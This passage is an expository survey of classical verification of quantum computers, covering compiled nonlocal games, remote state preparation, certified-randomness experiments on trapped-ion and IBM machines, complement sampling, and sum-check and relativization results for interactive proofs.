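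These two bounds are qualitative. They show that any excess vanishes as the key gets longer, but not how fast, so they guarantee nothing for the key length a verifier actually uses. *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) took a step towards numerical bounds with a series of optimisation problems that search for proofs of the kind that survive compilation. *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* (2025) then gave quantitative results for two-prover games, and *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (Baroni, Klep and colleagues, 2025) gave them for any number of provers. According to Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Compiling Any MIP\*, into a (Succinct) Classical Interactive Argument*, this last paper settled whether the compiler is sound against quantum provers.

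Huang and Kalai designed a compiler that doesn't encrypt the questions. They write the whole game, including the honest provers' operations, as one circuit, so a cheating prover can choose only the starting state. The prover uses commitments like Mahadev's to show that some starting state makes the verifier accept. The messages stay short even for long games, but the prover needs many copies of the starting state and has to turn each one into a history state.

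### Secret qubits without a quantum channel

Holler and Natarajan avoid history states and their shrinking energy gap by returning to Broadbent's protocol. They use a compiled game to make the prover prepare the secret qubits itself. In this technique, called remote state preparation, the verifier and prover exchange classical messages, after which the prover holds a quantum state that only the verifier can identify.

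For each qubit, the verifier picks one of five measurements at random: X, Y, Z or one of the two that lie halfway between X and Y. It encrypts the list of choices and sends it to the prover. An honest prover prepares one EPR pair per entry, measures half of each pair under encryption and returns the encrypted results. The other half of each pair is now in one of the ten states that Broadbent's verifier prepares, two for each measurement. The verifier decrypts the results and so knows which state each remaining qubit is in, while the prover has seen the list and the results only in encrypted form.

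The verifier then selects qubits that suit a computation round, an X-test or a Z-test, tells the prover their positions and continues as if it had just sent them. In a computation round, for example, qubits from Z measurements serve as the encrypted zeros, and each measurement result is the key bit a. The list must contain more than five times the required number of qubits so that each measurement occurs often enough.

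To check that the prover holds these states, the verifier usually runs a test instead, adapted from Coladangelo and colleagues' leash protocol. The test also begins with an encrypted question, padded to the same length, so the prover must give its encrypted answer before it can tell that this is a test. An honest prover always passes five of the six parts and passes the sixth, a CHSH game, 85.4 percent of the time, so it passes 97.6 percent of the time overall. If a prover comes within ε of this rate, an efficient observer can distinguish its qubits from the ideal ones only with an advantage on the order of √ε, apart from a tiny error due to the encryption. With ideal qubits, a false claim passes Broadbent's part with probability at most 7/9, as before.

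### Why the cost falls

Holler and Natarajan estimate that the shrinking energy gap makes the total computation in Mahadev's protocol grow as g³, where g is the number of gates in the circuit, so doubling the circuit multiplies the computation by eight. Broadbent's protocol needs the same number of repetitions for a circuit of any size, so doubling the circuit only slightly more than doubles the computation in their version of it.

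This saving would disappear if each qubit became harder to certify as the number of qubits grew. An earlier protocol by Gheorghiu and Vidick prepares the same ten states, but reducing the error per qubit to ε takes resources on the order of 1/ε³. With g qubits, ε has to be about 1/g, so the total grows as g⁴, which is worse than Mahadev's protocol. In Holler and Natarajan's test, the error doesn't depend on the number of qubits.

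The encryption adds little computation because the prover uses it only for Alice's measurements, which it can mostly do in parallel, and runs the main computation outside it. The total computation is g times a power of log g if LWE is secure even against sub-exponential-time attacks, and slightly more if it is secure only against polynomial-time attacks. But the prover has to wait for the verifier after each layer of T gates, so deep circuits take many rounds, whereas Mahadev's protocol always takes four messages.

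### What complex conjugation leaves open

As in two-prover games, the verifier can force the prover to treat every qubit alike but can't distinguish the honest strategy from its complex conjugate. The prover might therefore hold (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2 wherever the verifier expects (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2, and likewise for the other states with complex amplitudes.

Having conjugated qubits instead of the correct ones doesn't help a cheating prover. Any attack on the conjugated qubits succeeds exactly as often as the conjugated attack on the correct ones, and Broadbent's bound of 7/9 covers every attack. But the prover might combine the two cases in a quantum superposition, where interference could affect its chance of success. Gheorghiu and Vidick's protocol does not generally exclude this. Holler and Natarajan prove that an efficient prover can't keep such a superposition consistent between the encrypted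 and the open parts of the test. To any efficient observer, the prover's state looks as if a coin toss had decided between the correct qubits and their conjugates, and the bound applies in either case.

The proof does not fully certify the entanglement between the qubits that the prover measures under encryption and those it keeps. A cheating prover might pass the test with far less entanglement than an honest one. The result for BQP still holds, because Broadbent's protocol uses only the qubits the prover keeps. But such a prover would show that a strategy can do well in a compiled game without resembling anything two separate provers could do.

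## Certified randomness and tests run on real machines

Today's quantum computers can run only small or simplified versions of the protocols for classical verifiers. A successful run may support the claim that the device is quantum, that its output is random, or that its answer to a chosen problem is right. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, a device that passes the claw-based test may still answer a chosen problem incorrectly, and a correct factorisation may have come from a classical computer.

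### Randomness from the claw-based test

A quantum device can easily generate random bits, but a distant user has no obvious way to tell whether someone chose them in advance. Lotteries and some cryptocurrencies need that assurance. Statistical tests can't provide it, because a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string, can pass every efficient test. Aaronson and Hung (2023) point out in *Certified Randomness from Quantum Supremacy* that any efficient classical server could secretly replace its random source with such a generator, and no efficient user would notice. A single remote device can therefore prove that its bits are random only if it is quantum.

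The claw-based test provides such a proof if LWE is hard, because a device that passes reliably can't have a predictable choice of preimage. Measuring a quantum state barely disturbs it if the result is predictable, so a device with a predictable choice could report the preimage and then still answer the equation question. The adaptive hardcore bit property rules this out. Each round therefore supplies up to one random bit. The verifier uses some randomness to choose its questions, but if it asks for equations only occasionally, it can gain more than it uses.

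Cryptographers measure this unpredictability as min-entropy. If the most likely output has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits, so 56 fair coin tosses have 56 bits. A device that returns a fixed string half the time and 56 fair tosses otherwise has only about one bit, because anyone who guesses the fixed string is right half the time. Smooth min-entropy is the same measure but allows for a tiny change in the probabilities. A classical procedure called an extractor can turn the device's output into a shorter, almost perfectly random string whose length in bits is about equal to the smooth min-entropy.

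### Random circuits as a test

The claw-based test requires large, precise circuits. Random-circuit sampling is much easier to run. The verifier sends a circuit of randomly chosen gates, and the device runs it, measures all n qubits and returns the resulting string. The verifier then works out the ideal probability p(x) of each returned string x and calculates the score

2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1.

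Strings chosen uniformly at random have an average probability of 2⁻ⁿ and score 0. A perfect device returns likely strings more often, which for large random circuits doubles the average probability and gives a score of 1. With typical noise, the score is close to the fidelity of the device's quantum state.

The verifier isn't efficient, because calculating p(x) takes time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ. For the largest circuits, nobody can calculate the score, so experimenters estimate it. They extrapolate from smaller or simpler circuits, or run a circuit forwards and then backwards and count how often the qubits return to their initial state. Hangleiter (2026) describes these methods in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* Sedrakyan, Zhang and Karapetyan (2026) used such estimates for 61 qubits of a machine that anyone can rent online, in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit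 sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*. They estimated the score at 0.0023 and reported that a million samples took 19 seconds and would take the supercomputer Frontier more than a century.

Estimates of classical running times have proved unreliable. When Google ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2019, with 53 qubits, the best estimate was that a classical computer would need 10,000 years. Researchers can now match its samples within minutes. Some classical programs also reach scores of the same order as the experiments by cutting the circuit into small pieces, without producing anything close to the right quantum state. Hangleiter still concludes that the later experiments show a real quantum advantage, and compares them to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which were convincing even though they had loopholes. Accepting such loopholes is reasonable when testing nature,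 but it doesn't protect a user from a dishonest prover.

### From hard sampling to random bits

Aaronson and Hung showed that random-circuit sampling can also certify randomness. A device could score well above 1 without any randomness by always returning the likeliest string for each circuit, but finding that string seems to take exponential time even for a quantum computer. A cheating device can easily remove a little randomness. For example, it could run each circuit about a thousand times and return a string that starts with ten zeros, which removes about ten bits of min-entropy. Removing each further bit roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

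If a suitable hardness assumption holds, the outputs of any efficient device that passes the test must contain min-entropy proportional to n. *On Certified Randomness from Fourier Sampling or Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) calls this assumption a custom conjecture, so it has had much less scrutiny than LWE. Aaronson and Hung support the assumption with a proof in an idealised model with a random oracle.

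The verifier needs about as much computing power to check a sample as a cheating prover needs to fake one, but it has more time. The prover has to answer every circuit within seconds, while the verifier can pick a few circuits at random and spend days checking them. The computing power needed for checking limits the method to about 60 qubits, where faking a sample takes a lot of computing power but is still possible.

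### Certified randomness at Quantinuum

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, ran such a protocol over the internet on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1. They required a score of at least 0.3 and an average response time of at most 2.2 seconds. The machine scored 0.32 and took 2.154 seconds per sample. Simulating one of the circuits exactly would have taken the entire Frontier supercomputer about 100 seconds.

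The researchers collected 30,010 samples from the quantum computer H2-1 and scored 1,522 of them using Frontier and three other supercomputers. Frontier alone would have needed more than 42 hours to score those 1,522 samples, while H2-1 produced that many in under an hour.

The analysis considers a prover that returns some honest quantum samples and simulates the rest classically. With four times Frontier's computing power, it could simulate each circuit in time, but only with a fidelity of about 0.09. To score 0.3 on average, it would need honest quantum samples in roughly a fifth of the rounds. Since the verifier scored so few samples, a lucky prover could pass with fewer. With a one-in-a-million chance of error, the run guarantees 1,297 quantum samples. Each contributes 55 bits, and subtracting 22 bits for smoothing leaves a certified smooth min-entropy of 71,313 bits, about 4 percent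 of the raw output.

This guarantee is fragile. Against a prover with six times Frontier's power, the same data certify practically nothing at that level of confidence. A secret simulation method 50 percent faster than the known ones would have the same effect as the extra computing power. The analysis also leaves out cheating strategies that mix quantum and classical computing in more complicated ways.

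*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) raises the further objection that if a certificate rests on extrapolation from small circuits, a dishonest prover could fake the small-circuit results with a classical computer. This objection doesn't apply to the H2-1 run, because Liu and colleagues calculated the score from the full-size circuits.

A second experiment gave the prover much less time. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) used 64 qubits of Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios computer. They sent each circuit one layer at a time and revealed whether to measure each qubit in the Z or X basis only once the state was ready. Answers arrived an average of 30 milliseconds after that. The first experiment had discarded whole batches of circuits that failed or came back late, but this one scored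 each late answer as zero. The supercomputer Aurora checked 11,961 of the 23,651 rounds, and the score was 0.586.

They certified 0.53 bits of min-entropy per output bit against a prover of the same restricted type with five times Aurora's power, though with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. The certified rate falls to 0.14 against a prover that can do any other quantum computation but can run each challenge circuit only once, with a fidelity of at most 0.65. No one has proved that a classical prover can't save time by preparing before it learns the measurement bases.

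### Interactive tests with trapped ions

Claw-based tests don't need a supercomputer, because the verifier's trapdoor makes checking easy. In *Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements* (2021), Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues ran two versions with up to 11 trapped-ion qubits, one based on LWE and one on factoring. The prover has to measure some qubits while keeping the others intact for the next question. Light from the measured ions can disturb their neighbours, so the experimenters split the chain of ions and moved the parts about half a millimetre apart.

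Let p be the probability of a correct preimage and r the probability of passing the other kind of question. For the LWE version, the classical limit is

p + 2r ≤ 2.

This limit follows from the adaptive hardcore bit property. A program with a correct preimage gets the equation right at most half the time, so r is at most p/2 + (1 − p), which rearranges to p + 2r ≤ 2. A perfect quantum prover reaches p + 2r = 3. For the factoring version, the limit is p + 4r ≤ 4, and a perfect quantum prover reaches about 4.41.

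The ions' scores exceeded the limit by more than six standard deviations in every LWE instance, and by more than four in the factoring version, except for the number 21, which required the deepest circuit. But numbers this small are easy to factor, and a classical program that finds the claws passes every time. The runs therefore show that the hardware can carry out the steps, but they are evidence only against classical devices that don't run a program to solve the puzzle. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a test beyond the reach of classical computers would need about 1,600 qubits.

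### Mahadev's protocol on eight qubits

*Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the University of Innsbruck that used a simplified version of Mahadev's protocol to check the answer to a chosen problem. The problem is whether measuring a single qubit after applying one gate gives 0 with a probability above 60 percent or below 10 percent. The history state of this computation takes two qubits, and committing to each of them takes three more, for a total of eight.

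If the right answer is "yes", the honest prover can prepare a state with energy below 0.4. If it is "no", every state has energy above 0.5. Noise raised the measured energies so much that the experiment confirmed "yes" only for circuits that gave 0 at least about 96 percent of the time. The commitments caused much of this noise. The experimenters measured the history state's fidelity as about 94 percent directly and 85 percent through the protocol.

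The run offered no protection against a dishonest prover. Its functions were fixed and acted on two bits, so the prover could see the preimages and the basis the verifier wanted. The problem was also trivial, and Gheorghiu told Physics World (*Can a classical computer tell if a quantum computer is telling the truth?*) that an ordinary laptop could reproduce the computation. According to the same article, a secure version would need more than 100 qubits. Zhu and colleagues' estimate for a test of quantumness alone suggests that the real number is far higher.

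### Complement sampling

Quantinuum researchers have designed a test that is quick to check and has a proven classical limit. *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity* (Benedetti, Buhrman and Weggemans, 2025) introduced the task, called complement sampling. A referee secretly divides all strings of n bits into two halves, S and its complement. The player receives one copy of the state |S⟩, an equal superposition of all the strings in S, and has to name a string outside S.

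In *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality*, Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues (2025) divided the strings in a simple way. The referee picks a secret nonzero string u and a bit b, and S contains every x with u·x = b. If u is 101 and b is 0, for example, S consists of 000, 010, 101 and 111. A classical player can only measure the state, which gives one string from S, and then name a different string. If it sees 010, four of the seven other strings are outside S, so it wins with probability 4/7. For n-bit strings the probability is 2ⁿ⁻¹/(2ⁿ − 1), which quickly approaches one half as n grows, and no classical strategy does better.

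A quantum player can always win. Let |S̄⟩ be the equal superposition of the strings outside S, and |+ⁿ⟩ the state in which every qubit is |+⟩. This state contains all strings equally, so it equals (|S⟩ + |S̄⟩)/√2. The player applies the operation 2|+ⁿ⟩⟨+ⁿ| − I, which gives

(|S⟩ + |S̄⟩) − |S⟩ = |S̄⟩,

and a measurement then produces a string outside S.

On Quantinuum's H2-2, the quantum strategy won 97 of 100 rounds with strings of 5 bits and 298 of 500 with strings of 37 bits, which took 55 qubits. A classical player would do as well as the 37-bit result less than once in 10,000 attempts. Nature Communications has since published the work. Starr (2026), in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*, highlighted that the gap between quantum and classical performance grows exponentially. The gap is the ratio of the quantum score to the best classical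 score, where a score is the average of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. It grows because the best classical score shrinks towards zero, even though the machine's win rate fell to 60 percent.

The classical limit requires no unproven assumption because it concerns information, not computing power. A classical computer that knew u and b could win every round, so the circuits don't have to be hard to simulate. The user has to trust the referee, which needs its own quantum device to prepare |S⟩. In the experiment, the referee and the player shared one chip. The experimenters used teleportation to imitate a channel between them for strings of up to 15 bits, and left the channel out for longer strings. A convincing version would use two separate computers with a quantum link.

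Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (*Demonstrating an Unconditional Separation Between Quantum and Classical Information Resources*) also avoided unproven assumptions by comparing how much memory quantum and classical devices need. They used 12 qubits for a task that provably takes at least 62 classical bits.

### IBM's certificate and the classical response

IBM (2026) announced on 30 July that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation beyond leading classical methods and had evidence that the result was accurate. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from a random Clifford circuit. Classical computers can simulate such circuits, so the experimenters can measure the fidelity efficiently. They then insert T gates to make the circuit hard to simulate.

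Additional qubits check for errors during each run, and the experimenters keep only the runs with no detected errors. They place T gates only where the gates won't affect the checks. On this hardware, a T gate is just a change in how the control system tracks a qubit's phase, so it adds no noise. The hard circuit should therefore have almost the same fidelity as the easy one.

In the revised version of the experiment, with 64 data qubits and 12 check qubits, the Clifford circuit had a fidelity of 0.38. Simulations of the noise showed that adding 314 T gates could lower this by at most about 0.01. After allowing for statistical error, Martiel and colleagues put the fidelity of the hard circuit at no less than 0.349. The machine produced 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes.

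This check is efficient, but it certifies the device, not the samples. The user has to trust that the operator ran both circuits under the same conditions. A dishonest operator could run the Clifford circuit properly and make up the samples for the hard one.

Classical simulations also weakened the hardness claim. The circuit IBM announced in July had 70 data qubits in a line, and other researchers simulated it with about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. The experimenters then moved to the 64-qubit version, with the qubits in a ring. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) sampled that circuit on eight graphics processors in about the same time as IBM's machine (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*). Their samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908.

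Qiu and colleagues trace this success to the checks. A T gate leaves the checks unaffected only where they would also miss a Z error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. As a result, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten of the 73 layers, and only one is in the first 50. Late T gates add little computation to a classical simulation. The experimenters responded with another circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half. Qiu and colleagues' methods can't simulate this circuit, but it uses fewer checks, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues caution that two circuits don't establish a general trade-off, and they found no proof that a circuit that is hard to simulate must have a weak certificate.

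### Why no experiment has every property

An ideal experiment would quickly check the answer to a chosen problem that classical computers can't solve, and the check would work even against a dishonest prover. The table shows how close each experiment comes to this ideal.

| Experiment | Claim it tests | Beyond classical simulation? | Efficient check? | What the user must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
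| Zhu and colleagues, 11 qubits | Device is quantum | No | Yes | Prover doesn't solve the tiny puzzles |
| Stricker and colleagues, 8 qubits | Answer is right | No | Yes | Prover doesn't exploit the toy functions |
| Liu and colleagues, H2-1, 56 qubits | Output is random | Only within the time limit | No | Prover has limited computing power and strategies |
| Liu and colleagues, Helios, 64 qubits | Output is random | Only within the time limit | No | Similar limits, and no useful preparation |
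| Benedetti and colleagues, 55 qubits | Device is quantum | Not required | Yes | Referee is trustworthy and leaks nothing |
| Martiel and colleagues, 64 data qubits | Samples have high fidelity | No; newer circuit unresolved | Yes | Operator is honest and noise stays the same |

A quick check needs some structure in the task that helps the verifier but not a cheating prover. Random circuits suit today's machines because the circuits have so little structure, but that also leaves the verifier with no shortcut. IBM's circuits have enough structure for an efficient check, but Qiu and colleagues used some of that structure to make the circuits easier to simulate. Trapdoor functions hide the useful structure behind a secret key, but computing them in superposition takes more qubits and more accurate gates than these experiments had.

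Error correction could close the gap by combining many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. Hangleiter expects machines with 100 logical qubits, built from 1,000 to 10,000 physical ones, to run up to a million gates. He proposes that such machines aim for a quantum advantage that a classical computer can check, though theorists still have to find a test small enough to run on them. Checking a chosen computation will take an even larger machine, since Mahadev's prover has to commit to every qubit of the history state using a function large enough to be secure.

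## One prover and no cryptography

Gottesman asked whether there is a protocol with a classical verifier, a single efficient quantum prover and no cryptography. The theorem IP = PSPACE nearly provides one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains BQP. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with an efficient classical verifier. But in the protocol behind this theorem, called sum-check, the prover needs more computing power than an efficient quantum prover has.

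### Checking a sum over paths

Suppose a circuit starts with two qubits in |00⟩, applies a Hadamard gate to each, flips the sign of |11⟩ and applies a Hadamard gate to each again. Between the two layers of Hadamards, the circuit can pass through 00, 01, 10 or 11. The first three paths each contribute ¼ to the final amplitude of |00⟩ and the path through 11 contributes −¼, so the amplitude is ½. The number of paths can double with every Hadamard gate, so adding up their contributions takes exponential time. But a classical computer can add them one at a time and reuse its memory, which is why BQP lies in PSPACE.

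Sum-check lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the paths. In the example, the polynomial P(x, y) = 1 − 2xy gives the sign of each path. The prover claims that the four signs add up to 2, and both parties calculate modulo a prime, say 101.

1. The prover sends g(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1), which is 2 − 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover now has to show that P(7, 0) + P(7, 1) equals g(7), which is −12.
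3. The prover sends h(y) = P(7, y), which is 1 − 14y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −12.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, calculates P(7, 5) = −69 itself and compares it with h(5).

If the prover claims that the sum is 3, it has to send a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 3, so it cannot send the correct one, 2 − 2x. Two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one point, so these two differ at the verifier's random number with probability at least 100/101. The prover is then left with another false claim, about a shorter sum. The next round works the same way, and after it the verifier can check the remaining claim without help. The original false claim passes with probability at most 2/101. A longer sum takes one round per variable, and a larger prime keeps the error small.

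### Why a quantum computer cannot play the prover

In step 2, one variable has the value 7, which is not a bit, so the sum no longer adds up the paths of the circuit. The prover also has to give the sum's exact value. A quantum computer can't do this even for the original sum, because running the circuit repeatedly only gives an estimate of an amplitude, with an error that shrinks polynomially with the number of runs.

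*A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP* (Aharonov and Green, 2017) presents a protocol for quantum circuits and explains why the verifier can't accept approximate answers. The prover claims a value for the amplitude of |0…0⟩ at the end of a circuit. In each round, the verifier replaces one gate with random rotations of single qubits, and the prover sends an 8-by-8 matrix that describes the three qubits the next gate acts on. At the end only single-qubit rotations remain. These don't entangle the qubits, so the verifier can calculate the final amplitude one qubit at a time.

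The verifier checks a matrix against the previous one using only its trace, the sum of its eight diagonal entries. A prover whose claim is wrong by δ can spread the error evenly by adding δ/8 to each diagonal entry. If u is the verifier's next rotation, the new error is δ times the trace of u, divided by 8. On average this is smaller than δ by a constant factor. If each round halved the error, an error of ½ would fall below one in a million after 19 rounds, and the protocol has a round for every gate. A verifier that tolerates an honest quantum computer's imprecision would not detect the remaining error. Aharonov and Green note that a cheating prover can shrink its error in the same way in the original protocol for IP = PSPACE.

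The honest prover in their protocol therefore needs exponential precision. A quantum computer could achieve this with postselection, the ability to keep only runs in which certain qubits give a chosen result, however unlikely. On a real machine, such runs would take exponentially long to appear.

Aharonov and Green took the idea from a protocol in *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (Aharonov, Arad and Vidick, 2013). That protocol translates the circuit into a local Hamiltonian and encodes the result in the trace of a matrix built from powers of the Hamiltonian. The verifier then narrows the claim down with random projections of single qubits. This preserves more of the computation's quantum structure than sum-check does, but nobody knows how to run the protocol's honest prover on an ordinary quantum computer either.

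### Problems that a quantum computer can prove

For some problems, an efficient quantum prover can convince a classical verifier without any assumption. Mantri lists the known ones:

- **Factoring**, and other problems for which a quantum computer can find a certificate, take one message.
- **The order of a solvable group** is the number of elements in a group of a certain kind, built up in steps from commutative groups. A protocol by Le Gall and colleagues takes three messages, or two if the verifier already has the prime factors of the order.
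- **Some problems about circuits with two basis changes**, such as two layers of Hadamard gates, take one message.
- **Recursive Fourier sampling** takes a number of messages that grows polynomially.

Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani introduced recursive Fourier sampling to show an advantage of quantum computers. It uses an oracle, a function that an algorithm can query but not inspect. In the simplest version, the oracle contains a secret string s of n bits and returns s·x for each query x, which is 1 if s and x both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. If s is 101, the queries 100, 010 and 001 return 1, 0 and 1, so a classical computer finds s in three queries. A quantum computer needs only one query, on a superposition of all n-bit strings. The query flips the sign of every x with s·x = 1, and a Hadamard gate on each qubit then turns the state into |s⟩.

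In the recursive version, each x leads to a smaller problem of the same kind with its own secret, and s·x equals g of that secret, where g is a fixed function with a one-bit output. The oracle answers only at the bottom of this tree of problems, and the task is to find g of the secret at the top. With l levels and n-bit strings, a classical computer needs on the order of nˡ queries and a quantum computer about 2ˡ. The quantum computer makes two calls per level because it has to undo each smaller calculation afterwards. For 1,024-bit strings and ten levels, the classical computer needs about 10³⁰ queries and the quantum computer about a thousand.

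McKague (2010), in *Interactive proofs with efficient quantum prover for recursive Fourier sampling*, showed how to check the answer. The prover names a string s′ as the secret at the top. If s′ is not the true secret s, then s′·x differs from s·x for exactly half of all strings x. For example, if s is 101 and s′ is 100, the two products differ whenever x ends in 1. The verifier picks a random x and calculates s′·x. To find s·x, it asks the prover for the secret of the smaller problem x. It tests that secret in the same way, continuing down the tree until the oracle supplies the answer.

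The verifier makes three such tests of every secret. Let p be the highest probability with which a prover can get a wrong answer accepted one level down. A test then misses a wrong secret with probability at most ½ + p/2, because either the random x doesn't reveal the error or the prover has to cheat again below. All three tests miss it with probability at most

(½ + p/2)³.

If p is at most ¼, this is at most 125/512, which is again below ¼. At the bottom level p is zero, so the soundness error stays below ¼ however many levels the tree has. With two tests per secret, the same bound would approach 1 as the tree got deeper.

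In the example with ten levels, the verifier makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 oracle queries, and an honest quantum prover makes fewer than 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It works because each question is a smaller copy of the original problem, which a quantum computer can solve exactly. A cheating prover can't shrink its error gradually, because each secret it names is either right or wrong.

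### What it means to relativize

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Many theorems relativize because their proofs simulate one machine on another step by step. For example, a quantum computer can run any classical program, and if the program queries an oracle, the quantum computer can make the same queries.

IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Suppose a prover claims that an oracle answers 0 to every string of 100 bits, and some protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier when this is true. Now change the answer for one randomly chosen string to 1. A cheating prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier will notice only if it queries the changed string. Even with a million queries, the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁴. So no protocol can work for such claims, although a computer with little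 memory could check all the strings one by one. As Aaronson and colleagues recount, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser proved in 1988 that some problems whose "no" answers have short certificates have no interactive proof relative to a suitable oracle.

If a formula rather than an oracle defines the function, the verifier can turn the formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 7. An oracle answers only for strings of bits, so sum-check can't start. The protocol by Aharonov, Arad and Vidick fails for a similar reason. At the end, the verifier has to calculate an energy that may depend on the sum of all the oracle's answers.

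Aaronson and colleagues proposed using relativization as a stand-in for prover efficiency. The algebraic methods that fail with an oracle also need an overly powerful prover, so they hoped that a protocol that worked with every oracle would lead to one with an efficient prover.

### Two provers and a table of amplitudes

In April 2026, Aaronson and colleagues showed that two provers can convince a classical verifier of any BQP computation relative to every oracle. Unlike the provers in the nonlocal games, these two share no entanglement.

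The protocol starts from an imaginary table that describes the quantum state after each gate. The table stores each state as a tree rather than a plain list of amplitudes, because the verifier could read only a few of the list's 2ⁿ entries and wouldn't know which ones mattered. The top of the tree holds the probability that the first bit is 0, the next level holds the probabilities for the second bit given each value of the first, and so on. Each complete string also has a phase, a complex number of length 1.

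The verifier can draw a random string from the state by tossing a weighted coin at each level of the tree, which means reading about n entries. It can calculate the amplitude of any string by multiplying the probabilities along its path, taking the square root and multiplying by the phase. In the earlier two-qubit circuit, the state before the last Hadamards is ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩). Every probability in its tree is ½ and the phase of 11 is −1, so the amplitude of 11 is −√(½ × ½) = −½.

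To check a gate, the verifier draws a string from the later state and calculates its amplitude. It compares this with the amplitude the gate should have produced from the earlier state. For a gate on two qubits, this takes at most four earlier amplitudes. A gate that queries the oracle only flips signs, so one earlier amplitude and one oracle query are enough. If the states differ noticeably from what they should be, the verifier will almost certainly detect the difference by checking a polynomial number of random strings.

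No one has to write the table down. The verifier sends its random choices to one prover, which returns all the entries that the check would read. The verifier then asks the second prover for just one of those entries and compares the answers. Since the second prover doesn't see the rest of the check, its answers amount to a fixed table. However, the honest provers are probably not efficient, because the table includes probabilities for bits that follow very unlikely sequences of earlier bits, and a quantum computer would need postselection to estimate them.

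### A quantum problem with no interactive proof

Aaronson and colleagues left open whether a single prover could do the same. In September 2026, Bouland, Huang and colleagues proved in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* that it could not. They constructed an oracle relative to which a quantum computer can solve a problem that has no interactive proof, even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power.

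The problem is called Forrelation. The oracle contains two functions, f and g, that assign +1 or −1 to every string of n bits. Their forrelation is

forr(f, g) = 2^(−3n/2) Σ f(x) (−1)^(x·y) g(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of strings x and y. It measures how well f matches the Fourier transform of g, and it always lies between −1 and 1. For example, let n be 2, let f be −1 for the string 11 and +1 for the other three, and let g be +1 everywhere. The sum is then 4, and the forrelation is 4/8 = ½. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis found a quantum algorithm that makes one query and accepts with probability (1 + forr(f, g))/2.

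For long strings, two random functions almost always have a forrelation close to 0. One way to generate a pair with a large forrelation is to draw an independent number from a bell curve for each string, calculate the Fourier transform of this list, and keep only the signs of both lists. The forrelation of the resulting pair is almost always at least ¼. The quantum algorithm accepts such a pair at least 62.5 percent of the time and a random pair about half the time, so a fixed number of repetitions is enough to distinguish them.

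Any one value of f and any one value of g are almost independent. The correlation between the two bell-curve numbers behind them has magnitude 2^(−n/2), which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for n = 100. The quantum algorithm combines all these tiny correlations, while a classical verifier can read only a few values. An all-powerful prover knows every value of both functions, so it might still be able to direct the verifier to the ones that matter.

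To rule this out, Bouland and colleagues consider the verifier's highest possible probability of acceptance as a function of the oracle's answers. A known conversion lets them assume that the verifier sends only random bits and queries the oracle at the end. The conversation then forms a tree. Where the verifier speaks, they average over its possible messages. Where the prover speaks, they take the maximum over its possible replies. They replace each maximum with a smooth approximation,

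(1/λ) log(e^(λu₁) + … + e^(λuₖ)),

where u₁ to uₖ are the values for the different replies. A larger λ follows the maximum more closely but makes the function bend more sharply. If the tree has depth d, and L limits both the length of a message and the number of queries, then the sizes of all the second derivatives add up to at most 2λdL². This total is polynomial in n, and it limits how strongly the verdict can depend on pairs of oracle answers.

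The proof then starts from random functions and gradually introduces the correlations. The resulting change in the acceptance probability is limited by the size of the correlations times the total of the second derivatives, which is an exponentially small number times a polynomial. The oracle's answers jump between −1 and +1, so the proof has to smooth them too. The smoothing error stays small because the tree function is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. On average, the best prover therefore gets forrelated pairs and random pairs accepted with almost the same probability.

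Ran Raz and Avishay Tal had already shown that a version of Forrelation rules out interactive proofs with a constant number of messages. The new proof covers any polynomial number of messages.

### Why two provers escape

A single prover sees the whole conversation, so one can find its best strategy by working backwards from the end and choosing the best reply at each point. With two provers, each sees only part of the conversation and has to give the same reply whenever two conversations look the same to it. Choosing the best reply separately for each conversation would in effect give that prover the other's messages, so one has to maximise over complete strategies, which are tables with exponentially many entries. The limit on the second derivatives then also becomes exponential, and the argument no longer rules anything out.

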